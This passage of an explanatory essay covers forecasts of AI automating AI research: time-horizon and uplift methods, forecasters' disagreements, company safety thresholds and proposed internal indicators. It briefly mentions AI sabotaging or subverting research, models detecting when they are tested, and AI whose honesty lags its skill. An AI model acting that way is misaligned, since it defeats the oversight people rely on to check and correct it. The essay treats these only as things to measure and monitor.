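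The measurements also don't extend very far. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic quotes METR as calling this "at the upper end" of what it could measure without new tasks, and METR regards longer measurements as unreliable. A three-month project is about 30 times longer than the longest reliable measurement. The test also consists of software tasks with clear criteria for success, whereas the goals of real projects often change halfway through, when an early result shows that the original question was the wrong one.

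Before AI can complete a three-month research project in one attempt, a company could divide the project into 12 week-long tasks. If AI succeeded at each task 80% of the time and nobody checked its work, all 12 would succeed only 7% of the time (0.8^12). But if a researcher checked the work every week and had the AI redo whatever had failed, most projects could succeed. On the four-month trend, AI reaches 80% on week-long tasks about a year earlier than on three-month projects. A tenfold increase in effort with people still supervising could therefore come well before AI can work unsupervised.

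### Why forecasters disagree

The time horizon is a poor guide to when an automated coder will arrive, because nobody knows how long a horizon such a coder needs. Kokotajlo originally thought it would need an 80% horizon of three years of work, then lowered this to one year because Opus 4.6 impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. At that rate, even a one-year horizon wouldn't be reached until autumn 2029, so his median forecast of mid-2028 also relies on faster doublings or on other evidence. Whether doublings will get faster is a major source of disagreement.

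In August 2026 AI Futures Project added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the gain, meaning the uplift minus one, grows exponentially. The wait for an automated coder is then

time = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with the part of the uplift above 1 doubling every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 at that rate takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in spring 2028.

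The result depends on today's uplift, which researchers have found very hard to measure. An uplift of 1.2, near the top of what METR's second trial found, gives a wait of 33 months, while the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported gives 13 months. The doubling time comes partly from the same kind of evidence. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling every two months, but the earlier survey covered only heavy users of Claude Code and the later one asked a different group. Kokotajlo settled on five months after correcting for an unusually strong model and deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

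A third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company with an automated coder would earn. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views. The agreement would be better evidence if different teams had applied the methods without knowing each other's answers.

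Lifland expects an automated coder later than Kokotajlo does, partly because he allows more time for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Their colleague Brendan Halstead is also less confident than the model, which gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 with his parameters. He puts it at 60%. He suspects that AI's honesty and judgement may improve more slowly than its technical skill, in which case companies would have a very capable coder that they couldn't leave unsupervised. But he sees a reason to expect an automated coder sooner in preliminary tests, which suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at choosing between research ideas when the results are easy to check.

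These forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention or voluntary pauses, both of which happened in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues add that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of that year. A realistic forecast should therefore be somewhat later than the published medians, though nobody has a good way to estimate how much later.

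### Which earlier forecasts were too fast or too slow

OpenAI's forecast has done best, at least by OpenAI's own account. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. But OpenAI itself defined the goal, built the system and measured the result. Meeting the first deadline is also weak evidence that OpenAI will meet the second, since carrying out a well-defined task takes a different skill from choosing what to study.

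*AI 2027* was slightly too fast. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about the scenario, that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when Kokotajlo began writing. At 75% of the scenario's pace, which is within the team's latest estimate, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. The statistical model published with the scenario gave December 2028 for a slightly stronger system, a "superhuman coder". Lifland didn't fully trust the model and guessed 2030, which he now thinks was the better estimate.

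The same group's next forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland thought time horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. Three months later, they shortened their estimates to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The Forecasting Research Institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

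In these few cases, forecasters tended to underestimate how fast AI would improve on tests and overestimate how much it would speed up research. But part of *AI 2027*'s error about research speed comes from the team's revised estimate of the starting point. If the pattern holds, forecasts based on time horizons may be right about the horizons but still put a ten-fold increase in research effort too early.

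### The thresholds companies have set

AI companies have written down in advance what kind of speed-up they would treat as dangerous. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls it "dramatic acceleration", which the 2025 version explained as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so the threshold was roughly thousandfold growth (35 × 35) in one year. A company could reach that figure partly by buying more chips. In its 2026 assessments, Anthropic instead asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

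OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement:

- *High*: the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.
- *Critical*: the model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustainably for several months.

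OpenAI's High level corresponds to roughly twice the research effort, since each researcher gains one colleague. The other levels are defined by how much faster progress becomes, so the effort needed to reach them depends on the parallelisation exponent λ. If λ is 0.7, ten times the effort makes algorithms improve five times as fast, which would meet OpenAI's Critical level. Doubling the rate of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold, takes about 2.7 times the effort. If λ is 0.4, the doubling takes nearly six times the effort and the fivefold speed-up takes 56 times. A company could therefore have ten times its former research effort without crossing OpenAI's Critical level, as long as its AI wasn't a superhuman scientist.

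Both companies require the speed-up to last, which helps rule out luck. Models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company releases a model every four months, each adds about five points at the normal pace and ten at double the pace. A single ten-point gain might be luck, but three in a row would be hard to explain that way. However, if progress became five times faster and a company needed four months to confirm it, the company would by then have made 20 months' worth of progress at the old pace.

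A company that crosses a threshold also doesn't necessarily stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's overhauled policy commits it to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping training while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. The company also decides for itself whether it has crossed its threshold, even if an outside evaluator such as Ajeya Cotra believes it already has.

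### What to measure inside a company

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 indicators, most of which only the companies can collect.

| Source of the data | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; how AI, people and mixed teams compare; whether oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability |
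| Surveys | What staff say about AI use and productivity; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by how closely people checked it; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers; how the company divides its compute; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

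Each of these measures has weaknesses. Test scores are easy to collect, but AI may have seen the questions in training, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. A rise in compute's share of research spending could mean that AI is replacing people, or only that the company is buying bigger computers. A falling number of researchers would be a clearer sign of automation, but staff numbers at frontier companies have been rising, and a company can automate a lot of work while it hires.

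The indicators are therefore more useful together. Suppose researchers spend less time writing code, a growing share of compute goes to running the company's own agents, and AI is allowed to start large experiments without approval. Any one of these changes could have another explanation, but all three would be strong evidence that AI is taking over the research. If defects in AI's work were also rising, people would be losing their ability to check it.

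Comparing teams could also give an early warning. If teams of people and AI do better than AI alone because the people catch its errors, human oversight is still useful. Once AI does as well alone, the company has a strong incentive to remove the people. Comparing safety teams with teams that make models more capable would show whether safety research is falling behind, as the paper suggests it may be.

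Companies have reasons to keep some of this private. The paper suggests they could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry-wide totals. Chan and colleagues say that current reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report.

### Separating AI's contribution from chips and staff

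Even a clear acceleration wouldn't show that AI had caused it. While AI was getting better at research, companies were also hiring quickly, and the world's stock of AI chips was growing about 3.3-fold a year. A simple comparison of early and late years can't separate the effects of these three changes.

When the causes multiply each other's effects, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose AI alone would double the pace of progress, extra chips alone would raise it 1.5-fold, and together they would triple it. Adding AI first raises the pace from 1 to 2, which is half of the total increase. Adding it after the chips raises the pace from 1.5 to 3, which is three quarters. METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration has this ambiguity on top of its other uncertainties. Better AI also brings in revenue that pays for chips, so some of the growth in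 chips is an indirect effect of AI.

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. With those shares, outsiders could estimate how fast total research effort was growing, by raising each input's yearly growth factor to the power of its share and multiplying the results. Suppose staff take 30% of spending and grow 2.5-fold, experimental compute takes 60% and grows 3.3-fold, and compute for agents takes 10% and grows tenfold. Research effort then grows by a factor of

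2.5^0.3 × 3.3^0.6 × 10^0.1 ≈ 3.4

If agents instead take 30% of spending, staff 25% and experiments 45%, effort grows 4.3-fold. If algorithms became three times as efficient that year, the estimated returns to research effort would be about 0.9 in the first case and 0.75 in the second.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask for the training compute of models released since 2024. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether improved algorithms or a larger training run made a new model better. They want staff figures to separate researchers from engineers and show seniority, since hiring 100 recruiters doesn't add to research. They would also like to know what share of technical advances AI produces, and how much improvement a company gets from spending the same money on agents, on people, or on both working together.

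The pace of research without AI is getting harder to observe. The AI Futures Project used to assume that the current rate of progress was about what people would achieve without AI. It dropped that assumption in August 2026 because AI had begun to speed up progress noticeably. METR has had trouble finding developers who will work without AI.

A company could avoid this problem by comparing two AI models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. For example, a company could give its newest model to half its teams, chosen at random, and leave the others with the previous one for a month, keeping staff and chips the same. Few researchers would refuse to use a model that was the best available a few months earlier. If the newest model scored one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trial would help to show whether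 a point increases research effort by anywhere near the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration seems to need. A month is probably too short to show whether the extra work leads to better models.
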